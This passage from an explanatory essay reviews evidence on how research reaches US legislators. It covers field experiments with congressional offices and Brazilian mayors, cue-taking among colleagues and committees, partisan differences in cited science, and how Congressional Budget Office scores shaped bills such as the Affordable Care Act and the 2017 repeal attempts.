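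Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices with the service introduced at least one bill with such language, but they do not make clear whether this means percentage points or a proportional increase. Overall, 65 percent of offices introduced such a bill. Assuming the two groups were the same size, the shares with and without the service were about 77 and 54 percent for a percentage-point difference, or 72 and 58 percent for a proportional increase. Each group had fewer than fifty offices, so the service would have changed the behavior of between six and eleven offices. Offices in the two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill of any kind.

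The effect on bills depends on a broad definition of research language. Crowley and colleagues counted both direct references to scientific evidence and calls for new studies, so a bill asking an agency to study child poverty would qualify even if the request were a delaying tactic. The researchers did not assess whether the bills' provisions matched what the research supports. In the accompanying survey, staff in offices with the service valued conceptual use of research about 7 percent more, but they did not place more value on instrumental use, the kind that would shape the text of a bill.

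Crowley and colleagues also did not follow the bills after introduction, so the trial cannot show whether the added language helped them get a hearing, attract votes or become law. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott 2023) cites a review of thirty years of federal bills on behavioural health, which found that bills referring to scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. This correlation does not establish that citing evidence helped the bills pass. For instance, senior sponsors have more staff to write long bills, which have more room to mention research, and more influence to pass them.

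A bill may cite only research that suits its sponsor. The Journalist's Resource describes an analysis, published in *Science*, of policy documents from congressional committees and think tanks between 1995 and 2021. Both parties cited more scientific work over time, but Democrats and Republicans cited very few of the same studies.

The service also takes a lot of researchers' time. In an earlier pilot with ten congressional offices, about thirty researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering requests (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024, *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*). Another team has adapted the service for the Texas legislature. Its initial evaluation, *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024), describes the legislators' health priorities and what the researchers knew about policy at the outset, but does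 not cover votes.

### Seventy-five emails

Email is much cheaper. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which the same Pennsylvania State group emailed research summaries to 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and to their staff, during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Another 1,016 legislators received nothing. Each email came from a researcher, linked to a short fact sheet and offered to answer questions. Legislators could receive up to 75 of them.

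The researchers then searched the legislators' social media posts for Covid-19 terms alongside any of about 200 phrases associated with research. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 percent more of these posts, with a confidence interval of 4 to 48 percent. The averages were low, at 1.59 posts in the group that got the emails and 1.36 in the other, because about 70 percent of the legislators wrote no such post in sixteen months.

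Most of the extra posts used concepts from research, such as risk factors and health disparities. Some legislators may just have been repeating vocabulary from the emails, which is a weak form of influence. The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misread a study would count as using it. Posts about producing new knowledge fell by 69 percent (the abstract gives 31 percent, apparently from misreading a ratio of 0.31). Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who received the emails may have thought there was already enough research, or that those who did not receive them may have wanted more studies to settle conflicting claims.

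### Mayors and city departments

Researchers have found clearer effects on policy where one official can act alone. Brazilian mayors have wide legal powers of their own. In a second experiment, Hjort et al. tested at a national convention of mayors whether research would change what their governments did. They invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter went through several randomised trials in which such letters had worked. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

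Between 15 and 24 months later, Hjort et al. asked local officials, mostly in finance departments, whether the municipality sent reminder letters. In the control group 32 percent did, and attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points. Officials in the tax departments had also become more convinced that the letters worked, so the information had spread beyond the mayor.

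The experiment by Hjort et al. is the strongest evidence that research can change policy, because it measured what governments did more than a year later. It is also close to a test of expert agreement, since the mayors heard about several studies that pointed the same way. But Hjort et al. acknowledge that a plain recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well. They chose taxpayer reminder letters partly because the letters are cheap and easy to introduce.

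American cities have failed to adopt equally simple measures even after testing them. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply behavioural science. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter or email, such as a request to pay a traffic fine. City staff helped design the messages, which were tested on their own residents.

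The cities later used the tested message in only 27 percent of cases. The strength of the result made surprisingly little difference:

| Result of the city's own trial | Share later adopted |
|---|---|
| The new message did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |

Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17 percent in the bottom third of trials to 38 percent in the top third, but the difference was not statistically significant either.

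Whether the city already sent that kind of message mattered far more. When the trial had altered an existing letter or email, the city kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases. When the trial had introduced a new message, the city kept it in 6 of 52. The gap was 55 percentage points, while the researchers and practitioners whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to predict it expected about 11. Cost does not explain the gap, because emails and other online messages showed the same pattern as paper letters. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to organisational inertia, since rewording an existing letter takes little effort, while a new one needs somebody to take charge of it. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful measures.

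Programmes and spending bills that legislatures have to renew are roughly equivalent to a city department's existing letter. If the same inertia operates in legislatures, expert findings would be more likely to change a programme that Congress is already renewing than to produce a new law. This is an extrapolation from city departments, and none of these experiments tested it.

### How far this is from a contested vote

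The effects are easier to compare as the number of extra actions for every hundred attempts.

| Experiment | Extra actions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Zelizer, 2015 | 5 cosponsorships per 100 briefings on a bill |
| Crowley and colleagues | 14 to 23 offices per 100 introduced a bill with research language |
| Scott and colleagues | 26 social media posts per 100 legislators emailed |
| Hjort et al. | 4 municipalities sending reminder letters per 100 mayors invited |

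The second, third and fourth figures come from arithmetic on the published results. All of these actions take little effort, and one office can do each without anyone else's agreement. Party leaders have little reason to object. In the vote model, this means party pressure is close to zero. Voters are also mildly favourable or not watching, and with so little effort required, a modest change in belief can be enough.

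Zelizer argues that cosponsorship is in some ways a better measure of a legislator's priorities than a vote, because members cosponsor far fewer bills than they vote for. But a member never has to defend the cost of a cosponsored bill that dies in committee, as ten of the sixteen bills in his study did. He does not claim that his results extend to fights like the one over President Obama's health care law, and says a one-page report probably would not change a senator's position on it.

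Researchers have avoided contested bills for an ethical reason. An experiment that changed the result of a close vote would affect people who never agreed to take part, so Zelizer limited his to issues with broad support in both parties. As long as researchers follow that rule, most of the evidence will come from issues on which legislators are easiest to persuade.

The small number of legislators also makes effects on votes hard to detect. Suppose researchers briefed half the House of Representatives on a bill that divided it evenly. Without accounting for party, they would have a four in five chance of detecting an effect only if the briefing raised the yes vote by about 13 percentage points, more than twice the effect Zelizer found on cosponsorship. Accounting for each member's party would make the estimate more precise, but fewer members would be open to persuasion on a party-line vote.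 Zelizer got enough data by pooling sixteen minor bills, and Congress rarely has sixteen comparable major ones.

Expert consensus is even harder to test this way. None of these researchers varied how many experts agreed. On a prominent issue, they also could not keep the consensus from the control group, because its members read the same news and talk to the colleagues who got the briefing. The researchers could randomise only an extra reminder of the consensus, and a weak response to the reminder would be little evidence of the effect of the consensus itself.

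## Cues from colleagues, committees and parties

Talking with colleagues is one of the main ways that legislators find out what a bill does. These conversations also complicate field experiments.

Few legislators could work out alone how to vote on every bill. Between 1979 and 2015, Congress held an average of 945 recorded votes per two-year term, on subjects from tax law to fishing nets. As a graduate student, the political scientist Christian Fong read some of the bills to see how he would vote. He said on the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) that he couldn't decide on about three quarters of them, although he knew his own opinions well and had no election to worry about.

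Members sometimes vote without reading what they are voting on. Zelizer opens his dissertation with a 1971 Texas House resolution commending Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology." Tom Moore introduced it as a prank on his colleagues and withdrew it after the House passed it unanimously.

A member who does not understand a bill can study it, which takes time from committee work and constituents, or miss the vote and risk having to explain it at the next election. If nearly everyone in her party agrees, she can vote with them and will usually be right by her own standards. On divisive bills, she can find a colleague who understands the subject and vote the same way.

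### Following a colleague

Donald Matthews and James Stimson gave the classic account of cue-taking in *Yeas and Nays* (1975), which drew on interviews with members of the House. Members said that when they were unsure what a bill would do, they found out how trusted colleagues with expertise in the subject intended to vote. The colleague had to be both trusted and expert, because a specialist whose aims differ from the member's is a poor guide, and so is a friend who knows no more than the member does.

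For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), Kingdon interviewed a random sample of House members in 1969. He asked each about a specific vote that was under way or just over, so that members had to reconstruct one decision instead of generalising about how they made up their minds. By Zelizer's account, members said that well over half the time they looked to someone else when deciding.

Interviews cannot show how many votes colleagues' advice changed, because people choose friends who already think as they do. A member who asks a like-minded colleague for advice may only be checking an opinion she already had. An early statistical test by Richard Born in 1976 found that members from the same state voted together no more often after one of them joined or left a committee.

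If members do follow specialists, an expert finding can influence a floor vote even if most members have never heard of it. Suppose toxicologists agree that a solvent in drinking water causes cancer. A committee aide reads their review and explains it to the member she works for, who questions the toxicologists at a hearing, helps write the exposure limit and decides to vote yes. A colleague who knows nothing about solvents but has often supported the member's bills sees that yes on the electronic tally and votes yes too.

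A legislator who follows a specialist colleague copies her judgment of the bill, which reflects much more than the toxicology. In the model of one vote, the specialist has already weighed the bill's cost, her party's wishes and her doubts about the remedy. If she accepted all of the toxicologists' review but still thought the bill too expensive, she would vote no, and so would her ally.

Staff, like members, pass on cues. Fong later worked for Senator Mike Lee on banking, trade and the budget. He read the bills himself, but he also called the staff of Senator Pat Toomey, whose judgement he valued, because they sometimes noticed things he had missed. Box-Steffensmeier et al. (2015) timed senators' votes from television footage of sixteen roll calls and found that committee leaders and senior senators generally gave the cues. They quote an aide to Senator John Thune recalling that Republicans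 came into the chamber on farm votes and asked "How did Conrad vote?", meaning Conrad Burns, a Republican from Montana.

Earlier in a bill's life, legislators may take cues from outside groups. In *Cue-Taking in Congress*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the letters that members circulate to ask colleagues for support, and found that endorsements from particularly well-connected interest groups helped bills gain cosponsors. A scientific society's endorsement could presumably have the same effect, but this evidence suggests the society would already need to be well connected.

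### The informational theory of committees

In a 1987 article, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued that a legislature sets up committees largely to produce knowledge. The rival theory is that committees help members trade favours, with farm-state members running agriculture and coastal members running fisheries. Gilligan and Krehbiel's informational theory starts from two problems, which Zelizer summarises in his dissertation. Individual legislators have little incentive to become experts, and experts have no credible way to share what they know.

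In the theory, members know what a bill says but are unsure what it will do. A committee can find out by studying the subject for months, which takes time its members could give to voters. When it sends a bill to the floor, the other members try to infer from it what the committee learned. They can't be certain, because a strict bill might mean that the danger is large or only that the committee likes strict rules. As Fong puts it, a pro-business conservative can infer little about an energy bill from the vote of an environmentalist liberal, however well informed the liberal is.

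A simple example illustrates how much of a committee member's information reaches the floor. It uses Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of biased advice, one of the formal models behind this literature. Suppose the limit on the solvent can have any strictness from 0 to 100. The right strictness for a floor member depends on the toxicology, and he initially thinks every value is equally likely. A committee member knows the toxicology but always wants a limit 10 points stricter than the one that is right for the floor member.

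If he believed her figures, she would gain by reporting 10 points too many. He knows this and could subtract 10, but then she would add 20, so he can't believe any exact figure she gives. He can, however, believe a rough report if "low" means under 30 and "high" means over 30. When she says "low" his best guess is 15, and when she says "high" it is 65. If the truth is exactly 30, she wants him to guess 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 she prefers 15 and above 30 she prefers 65, so she reports honestly.

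The table shows the same calculation for other gaps between their aims. A miss is the distance between the adopted limit and the limit he would choose if he knew the toxicology.

| Gap between their aims | Grades of danger she can credibly report | His average miss if he sets the limit | His miss if she sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 10.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 25 | 1 (no information) | 25 | 25 |

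The last column suggests why a majority in Congress would give up its right to amend a committee's bill. The House often does this through a closed rule, which makes members pass or reject the bill without changing it. With a gap of 10 points, the floor member does better to accept her limit, which is always 10 points too strict, than to set his own from her rough report, which leaves him 14.5 points off on average. She also has a reason to do the work, because she knows he will not rewrite the result. The comparison assumes that any limit she proposes is better for him than the existing law. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory, the floor can also reject the bill, which restrains her.

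At a gap of 25, following her advice is no better than guessing, and beyond that he should ignore her and guess. The theory therefore predicts that a legislature will avoid filling committees with members whose aims are far from those of the whole chamber. Krehbiel and others have tested this by comparing committees with their chambers. Zelizer objects that these comparisons examine committee membership and do not test whether the information changes anyone's position.

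A floor member learns more when he can also hear from a specialist with the opposite bias. Suppose one specialist always wants a stricter limit than he does, and a second always wants one 10 points laxer. If both give him the same figure without having struck a deal, he has little reason to discount it, since each had a motive to move the number in a different direction. On a committee, the two specialists might be the senior Democrat and the senior Republican.

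### When an ally joins a committee

Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, tried to separate influence from friendship. Parties make about 95 percent of committee assignments at the start of a Congress, just after an election, when much else is changing too. Fong therefore studied 289 cases in the House and Senate between 1979 and 2015 in which a member joined a committee partway through a Congress because someone else had died, resigned or moved.

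Fong then asked whether the new committee member's allies began to vote with that member more often on bills in the committee's field. He counted a colleague as an ally if she had cosponsored at least ten of the member's bills over the previous three Congresses, or at least five if the two belonged to different parties. He matched each member and ally with a similar pair of legislators, neither of whom sat on the committee, and compared how agreement changed in the two pairs.

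Allies had voted together on 73.5 percent of the bills in that field before the move. Afterward, their agreement rose by 2.9 percentage points more than that of the comparison pairs, or about four votes per Congress.

Other explanations fit the results less well. The effect was not strongest where the newcomer could threaten to stop cosponsoring his allies' bills, as it should have been if he had been pressing them for votes. His allies also started voting more like a longer-serving committee member whose record matched the newcomer's, so the effect did not come only from the newcomer changing his own mind. Agreement did not fall when members left a committee and lost their say over its bills, which suggests that colleagues value general knowledge of a field and not just familiarity with one bill.

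Fong multiplies the effect of about four votes per source by the average legislator's roughly 46 sources of cues, counting an ally once for each committee the ally sat on. This gives roughly 176 changed votes per Congress, or 18.4 percent of all votes, with a confidence interval from 5.4 to 31.5 percent. The calculation assumes that a tenth ally on a committee is as useful as the first. Two allies who sat through the same hearings probably repeat each other, so the true share could be well below 18 percent. Fong points out that his newcomers had little time to learn, which would make the estimate too low.

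For someone hoping to pass a bill, the effect of one specialist on one vote matters more, and it is small. In Fong's sample, about 3.3 percent of pairs of legislators were allies, which means around 14 allies per House member. If each ally becomes 2.9 percentage points more likely to vote with the specialist, she gains about 0.4 votes per roll call. But a fifth of legislators receive two thirds of the connections, and a member of that group would have closer to 50 allies and gain about 1.4 votes. More than a third of legislators have no allies in Fong's sense, so a researcher who persuades one of them has probably won only that legislator's vote.

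### Veterans bills and shared offices

Zelizer tested cue-taking with an experiment in the state legislature where he briefed members on veterans bills. Members shared offices in pairs and chose their office-mates. Each had a private room, but their assistants shared an outer room, where Zelizer also had a desk and noticed that the assistants talked all day. He therefore expected that if information from a briefing spread at all, it would spread to the office-mate. He compared members whose office-mates had been briefed on a bill with members whose office-mates had not.

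*Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer's 2019 article on the experiments of 2015 and 2016, reports that cue-taking influenced a large share of members' positions and occurred late in the life of a bill. In the podcast, Zelizer put the effect on an office-mate at about 60 percent of the direct effect, or about three more legislators for every five the briefings persuaded. That ratio is very uncertain. For 2016 alone, the staffer's briefings had an estimated effect of 4.4 percentage points on the member who heard them and 6.4 points on the office-mate, with standard errors of 3.7 and 3.0, according to the article's supplementary materials. The spillover could be larger than the direct effect, but the difference is more likely to be noise.

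Zelizer found that briefings and cues from office-mates reinforced each other. Legislators seem to become more willing to act on a claim after hearing it from both sources.

Because the assistants shared a room, the experiment cannot establish that members deferred to a colleague's judgement. An assistant may have told the assistant at the next desk what the bill would cost and what it was for, which would spread facts without anyone taking a cue. This matters for expert consensus because the next person can check evidence passed on as facts but not a copied vote.

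Zelizer and Fong both doubt that members follow colleagues as much when voters are watching. Zelizer expects much smaller effects on issues that legislators have already thought about a lot and are getting phone calls and party pressure over. Fong distinguishes between salient bills and important ones. Few voters have a view on industrial loan companies, one of his examples, but Congress still has to decide what they may do.

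### Leaders who control the text

Members need to know what is in a bill as well as whether the problem it addresses is real, and party leaders have some control over what members learn about the bill. In *Legislating in the Dark* (2015), James Curry argued that leaders deliberately keep ordinary members uninformed, which makes the information leaders hand out more influential. For example, leaders can write a bill in private and release it shortly before the vote.

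Zelizer quotes members of both parties complaining that they had too little time to read bills. In 2017 Senator Jon Tester, a Democrat, protested that he had received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote. Dean Heller, a Republican, had complained that he lacked time to read President Obama's health care bill. But Tester had voted for the health care bill and Heller later voted for the tax bill, so members seem to object to haste mostly when the other party is responsible for it.

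Curry (2019) found in *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress* that committees could still influence their colleagues through specialised knowledge alone. Party leaders were by then often bypassing the traditional procedures that let committees block and shape bills. Curry interviewed congressional staff and studied every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008.

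If Curry is right, broad agreement among toxicologists does little for a member who has no time to check whether the bill sets the limit they recommended. She depends on someone who has read it, perhaps a committee member or her party's leadership. Allies on committees give her some independence from the leadership. Fong cites earlier work showing that senior members vote with their party less often than junior ones, and suggests this is because they have wider networks of well-informed colleagues.

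### The research each party sees

Specialists can pass on only the research they see, and that differs between the parties. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examines the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and in about 191,000 publications from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, and publications from left-leaning think tanks were over five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee changed from Republican to Democratic control, it made an average of 196 more citations in the following two years, though its subject stayed the same.

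Differences in agenda explain part of the partisan gap in which research gets cited. The House Energy and Commerce Committee cited more research on abortion, drunk driving and guns under Democratic control, and more on health insurance costs, opioids and air pollution under Republican control. To check for differences that agenda didn't explain, Furnas and colleagues matched documents with nearly identical titles. One pair was on the minimum wage, from the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both. The Urban Institute drew on research into who gains from a higher minimum wage, while the Employment Policies Institute cited work almost entirely on lost jobs.

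A legislator who relied on either document alone would have read real research but missed half the subject, and she might have concluded that the economists agreed. Whether members of Congress perceive a consensus may therefore depend on which think tank their staff read, though no one seems to have tested this.

A second article, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), found that 6.70 percent of the papers had citations from both left and right. Some overlap would happen by chance, but a paper with a single citation can't have any, so Furnas and Wang estimated the expected rate by shuffling the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations to each paper the same. The expected rate was 14.08 percent. Committees came closer to the expected rate than think tanks did, at 14.9 percent against an expected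 20.8 percent.

The papers shared by both parties cluster in taxation and public finance, health care costs and drug prices. Few are about environmental governance, including climate, or about race, gender and inequality. Even in the fields where the parties overlap most, they share fewer papers than expected by chance. The overlap is about half the expected rate in economics and only 20 to 25 percent of it in computer science, the field that produces most research on artificial intelligence.

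Papers cited by both sides tend to be older and more prominent among scientists. On average, they had about 63 times as many citations as a typical paper in their field, compared with about 35 times for papers cited by only one side. The gap in prominence shrank but persisted when Furnas and Wang compared papers on nearly the same topic. This may be because research needs time to become common ground, but it could equally be because staff on both sides cite famous papers.

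### What citations leave out

Counting shared citations is a poor way to measure agreement on a conclusion. Two committees could both accept that a solvent causes cancer but cite different studies, and the count would show no overlap. Two others could cite the same study for opposite purposes, one for its main result and the other for its limitations, and the count would include it as a shared source. Furnas and Wang acknowledge the second problem and do not claim that citations cause policy.

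The party labels are also rough. Furnas and Wang assign each congressional document to the party that controlled the chamber, but hearing records include witnesses' written statements. If Democrats on a Republican-run committee invited a climate scientist, her references would count as Republican citations. This probably makes the parties' citations look more alike than they are.

A low rate of citation also doesn't prove that Republicans ignore evidence, since they might get it from industry, regulators or people with practical experience. Furnas and colleagues tested part of this explanation using records of hearing witnesses that Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You published in 2023. They found no sign that Republicans called more witnesses from outside universities and research bodies, but they describe the analysis as preliminary. The same records show that committees have been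 holding fewer hearings and calling fewer witnesses, so staff have to get more of their expertise from written sources.

Much of that material comes from organisations allied to one party. The political scientist E. J. Fagan, in *The Thinkers* (2024), links the rise of partisan think tanks to the polarisation of American politics. People move between these think tanks, party organisations and government. Furnas and colleagues describe the think tanks as supplying legislators with ready-made analysis and policy proposals. A committee aide short of time can use both, with the research already selected.

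Trust probably shapes the selection too. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in and around American government, including congressional staff, lobbyists and judges. Among the Democrats, 96 percent trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, and 44 percent trusted them completely. Among the Republicans, the figures were 64 and 10 percent. Agreement among scientists is weaker evidence to someone who suspects they share a bias. Still, likely voters in both parties trusted scientists less than these insiders did.

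### Must the specialist belong to the same party?

Fong's results contradict the strict rule that expert consensus moves legislators only when specialists in their own party endorse it, though the evidence above suggests that rule and people who work on policy often state it as fact. When the newcomer to a committee and the ally belonged to different parties, their agreement rose by 4.5 percentage points, from about 55 percent. For allies in the same party, the rise was 1.4 points, from about 84 percent, and was not statistically significant.

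Fong's explanation is that a specialist from a member's own party usually tells her to vote the way she already planned to, while a colleague from the other party more often contradicts her party's line and so has more chances to change her vote. He also notes that same-party allies have less disagreement left to resolve, which could produce the difference by itself.

These cross-party allies are unusual, however. An ally had to have cosponsored at least five of the newcomer's bills in about six years, which suggests that she shared some of his aims. In the solvent example, the gap between them is closer to 1 or 5 points than to 25. The result gives no reason to think that a Republican would follow a Democratic specialist whose bills she had never supported. Fong also did not separate votes that the public cared about from votes that it ignored.

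His method would also miss the most important way a party's own specialists could matter, which is by changing the party line. If Conrad Burns persuaded Republican leaders to change their position on a farm bill, most Republicans would switch together, whether or not they were his allies. Fong compares allies with other members of the same party, so a shift by the whole party cancels out. Specialists could therefore have a large effect on the party line even though he finds a small effect within parties.

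Specialists sometimes depart from the party line. After legislators in Fong's study joined a committee, they voted with members of their own party who were not their allies a little under one percentage point less often. He takes this to mean that, as members learned a subject, they occasionally found reasons to vote against the party majority. An expert finding could similarly convince a party's specialist without changing most of the party's position.

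Fong found no sign that polarisation has made members less willing to follow an ally. The effect was 2.3 points before 1995 and 3.4 points afterwards, and the difference was not significant. But alliances between Democrats and Republicans have become less common since 2010, so members now have fewer colleagues in the other party whose judgement they would follow.

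## The Congressional Budget Office and the abolished Office of Technology Assessment

Congress also employs nonpartisan specialists. In the early 1970s, members complained that they depended on the president's agencies for facts about new technology and the budget, so they created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. CBO still operates, and committees routinely rewrite bills to get a more favorable cost estimate from it.

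### How CBO scores a bill

A score is CBO's official estimate of a bill's effect on the federal budget. CBO begins with a baseline, its projection of spending and revenue over the next ten years if current laws generally stay in place. If a tax cut is due to end in 2025 under current law, CBO assumes in the baseline that it will, even if every member expects Congress to renew it.

The Budget Act of 1974 requires CBO to estimate the budgetary effects of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO's analysts go through the provisions and estimate how many people would qualify for a benefit and how people and firms would respond. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, which also serves both parties, estimates the effects of most changes to tax law. The resulting score is the difference between the budget with the bill and the baseline, year by year and in total. CBO publishes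 the score, so supporters and opponents have the same figure.

CBO reports a single amount instead of a range, and aims for the middle of the likely outcomes. Its analysts may be unsure whether a programme would cost $50 billion or $150 billion, but members receive one number that they can compare with a limit. A score doesn't require experts to agree, because Congress has decided in advance whose estimate it will use.

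Much of CBO's work happens before a bill is public. In CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018), staff said they produce hundreds of formal estimates a year and help congressional aides with thousands of draft proposals and amendments. A committee chair who learns that a provision is too expensive can drop it before the bill is released, and the public record will not show CBO's influence.

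CBO published its final estimate for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, on 20 March 2010, the day before the House voted.

| Effect on the deficit, 2010–2019 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Medicaid and children's health insurance | +434 |
| Subsidies for buying private insurance | +464 |
| Tax credits for small employers | +40 |
| Penalties, a tax on expensive insurance plans and related effects | about −150 |
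| **Net cost of extending insurance** | **+788** |
| Other spending changes, mostly lower Medicare payments | −511 |
| Other revenue | −420 |
| **Total** | **−143** |

Extending insurance would cost $788 billion, and the other provisions would save or raise $931 billion, so the score was a deficit reduction of $143 billion. Obama had promised not to sign a bill that added to the deficit, and Democrats could cite the score to claim that he had kept his word.

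### Why the number matters

CBO describes its estimates as advisory and never recommends how to vote. Each year Congress can adopt a budget resolution that sets limits on spending and revenue, which the House and Senate Budget Committees enforce. If a bill breaks a limit, a senator can raise a point of order, a formal objection that blocks the bill unless the Senate waives it. Most budget waivers take 60 votes. In the model of one vote, a CBO estimate can therefore change how many yes votes a bill requires without changing any senator's p, B or C.

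Scores matter most in reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for bills on taxes, the debt limit and mandatory spending, which continues without an annual vote. Senators cannot filibuster a reconciliation bill, so a simple majority can pass it (American Hospital Association, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). A budget resolution first sets how much named committees may add to the deficit or must save, and scores determine whether they have complied. Congress has used the procedure to pass tax cuts, the climate subsidies of 2022 and the repeal of many of those subsidies in 2025.

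Committees soon began adding unrelated provisions to these protected bills. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate responded with the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd. It lets any senator object to a provision on several grounds, including that it has no effect on the budget, that its budget effect is merely incidental to a policy change, or that it would raise deficits beyond the years the bill covers. The nonpartisan Senate parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

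A large budget effect does not always save a provision under the Byrd rule. In February 2021, CBO estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the rule, still advised that the effect was incidental, and Senate Democrats took the increase out of their pandemic relief bill.

### Scores that changed the text of bills

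President Clinton's advisers hoped that competition between insurers would hold down costs under their 1993 health plan, but they did not expect CBO to estimate large savings from competition alone. Partly for this reason, they added limits on insurance premiums, which opponents attacked as price controls.

The Affordable Care Act also shows signs of being designed around CBO's ten-year estimates. The Senate bill started the new insurance subsidies in 2014, a year later than the House bill, so the ten-year total included only six years of subsidies. The law also created a voluntary long-term care insurance programme that would collect premiums for five years before paying benefits. CBO estimated that the programme would save about $70 billion by 2019, nearly half of the law's total deficit reduction. It warned that the programme would eventually add to deficits, but the official total covered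 only ten years. In 2011 the Obama administration concluded that it couldn't make the programme financially sound and abandoned it, and Congress repealed it in 2013.

In 2017 Republicans shaped a tax law in the same way. Their budget resolution let them add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and the official estimate was that the final bill would add $1.46 trillion. To avoid a Byrd rule objection about deficits in later years, they made the corporate tax cut permanent but ended most of the cuts for individuals after 2025. They also reduced the tax penalty for people without health insurance to zero. The Joint Committee on Taxation and CBO estimated that this would save more than $300 billion, because fewer people would sign up for subsidised insurance.

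These are large effects on the content of laws, but in each case the party had already decided what it wanted to do, and the score influenced the dates, the amounts and the choice of offsets. Legislators can also choose a worse design because it scores better, as happened with the long-term care programme.

### Did scores change votes?

CBO published its analysis of the Clinton health plan in February 1994. The administration had said the plan would reduce deficits by $59 billion between 1995 and 2000, but CBO estimated it would increase them by $74 billion. CBO also decided that employers' and individuals' mandatory premiums belonged in the federal budget, which made it easier to describe the plan as a government takeover. The plan died that September without a final vote in either chamber.

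The Heritage Foundation's *Understanding CBO Health Cost Estimates*, published when Congress was again debating health care, says that "budget considerations helped to derail" the Clinton plan. That may be right, but insurers were already advertising against the plan, Democrats disagreed among themselves, and Republican leaders had decided to oppose any compromise. Because the plan never came to a vote, nobody can count how many members CBO's estimate swayed.

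A very favourable CBO score did not win the Affordable Care Act any Republican votes in the House, where it passed by 219 to 212 with 34 Democrats opposed. House leaders had waited for the score before holding the vote, and it may have kept a few Democrats who worried about deficits from defecting.

The best test of CBO's influence on legislators came in 2017, when Republicans tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act through reconciliation. CBO estimated how many more people would lack insurance in 2026 under each version of the repeal.

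| Repeal bill | More people uninsured in 2026 | Timing of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, first version | 24 million | 11 days before the planned vote | Leaders withdrew it |
| House bill, final version | 23 million | 20 days after the vote | Passed, 217 to 213 |
| Main Senate bill | 22 million (June version) | A month before the vote | Failed, 43 to 57 |
| Narrow Senate bill | 16 million | A few hours before the vote | Failed, 49 to 51 |

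The 24 million figure was on front pages within hours, and it gave moderate Republicans a reason to oppose the bill. But the first House bill also lost conservatives, who thought it kept too much of Obama's law. After leaders amended the bill to win back conservatives and offered moderates a little more money, the House passed it without waiting for a new estimate. Members knew roughly what it would be, since the amendments were unlikely to insure many millions more people.

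In the Senate, Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, said on the day of the June estimate that CBO's analysis showed the bill would not fix the flaws in the existing law, and that she would vote against taking it up. This is unusually direct evidence, because legislators seldom credit a particular document for a vote. But Collins had criticised the House bill months earlier, so the estimate may have given her a public reason for a decision she was already close to making. John McCain, whose vote defeated the last bill that summer, objected mainly to how his party had written it. In September he opposed another repeal bill and gave the lack of a full CBO estimate as one of his reasons.

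Scores affected the Senate bill in two other ways. The June estimate put its savings at $321 billion, but the reconciliation rules required it to save only as much as the House bill, $119 billion. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, could spend some of the difference, and his next draft added $45 billion for opioid treatment and $70 billion to hold down premiums. In July, the Senate voted on a version with additions that CBO had not yet scored, so the bill needed 60 votes to overcome a point of order. It got 43, so it would also have failed under a simple majority.

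### When a majority overrides the number

In July 2017 some House Republicans tried to abolish the division of CBO that produces cost estimates and have the office compile estimates from four think tanks instead. The House rejected their amendment by roughly three to one. Critics had some grounds for questioning CBO's accuracy. In 2010 it had projected that more than 20 million people would buy insurance through the new markets in 2016, and about 10 million did. But CBO projected such large coverage losses under the 2017 bills that, even with an error of that size, millions more people would still have been uninsured.

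In 2025 Republicans used a more effective method, which was to change the baseline. Most of the 2017 individual tax cuts were about to expire, and the party wanted to make them permanent in a reconciliation bill. Under CBO's usual current-law baseline, extending the cuts counts as a new cost because they are scheduled to end. Senate Republicans chose a "current policy" baseline, which assumed the cuts would continue. CBO published estimates of the Senate bill using both baselines.

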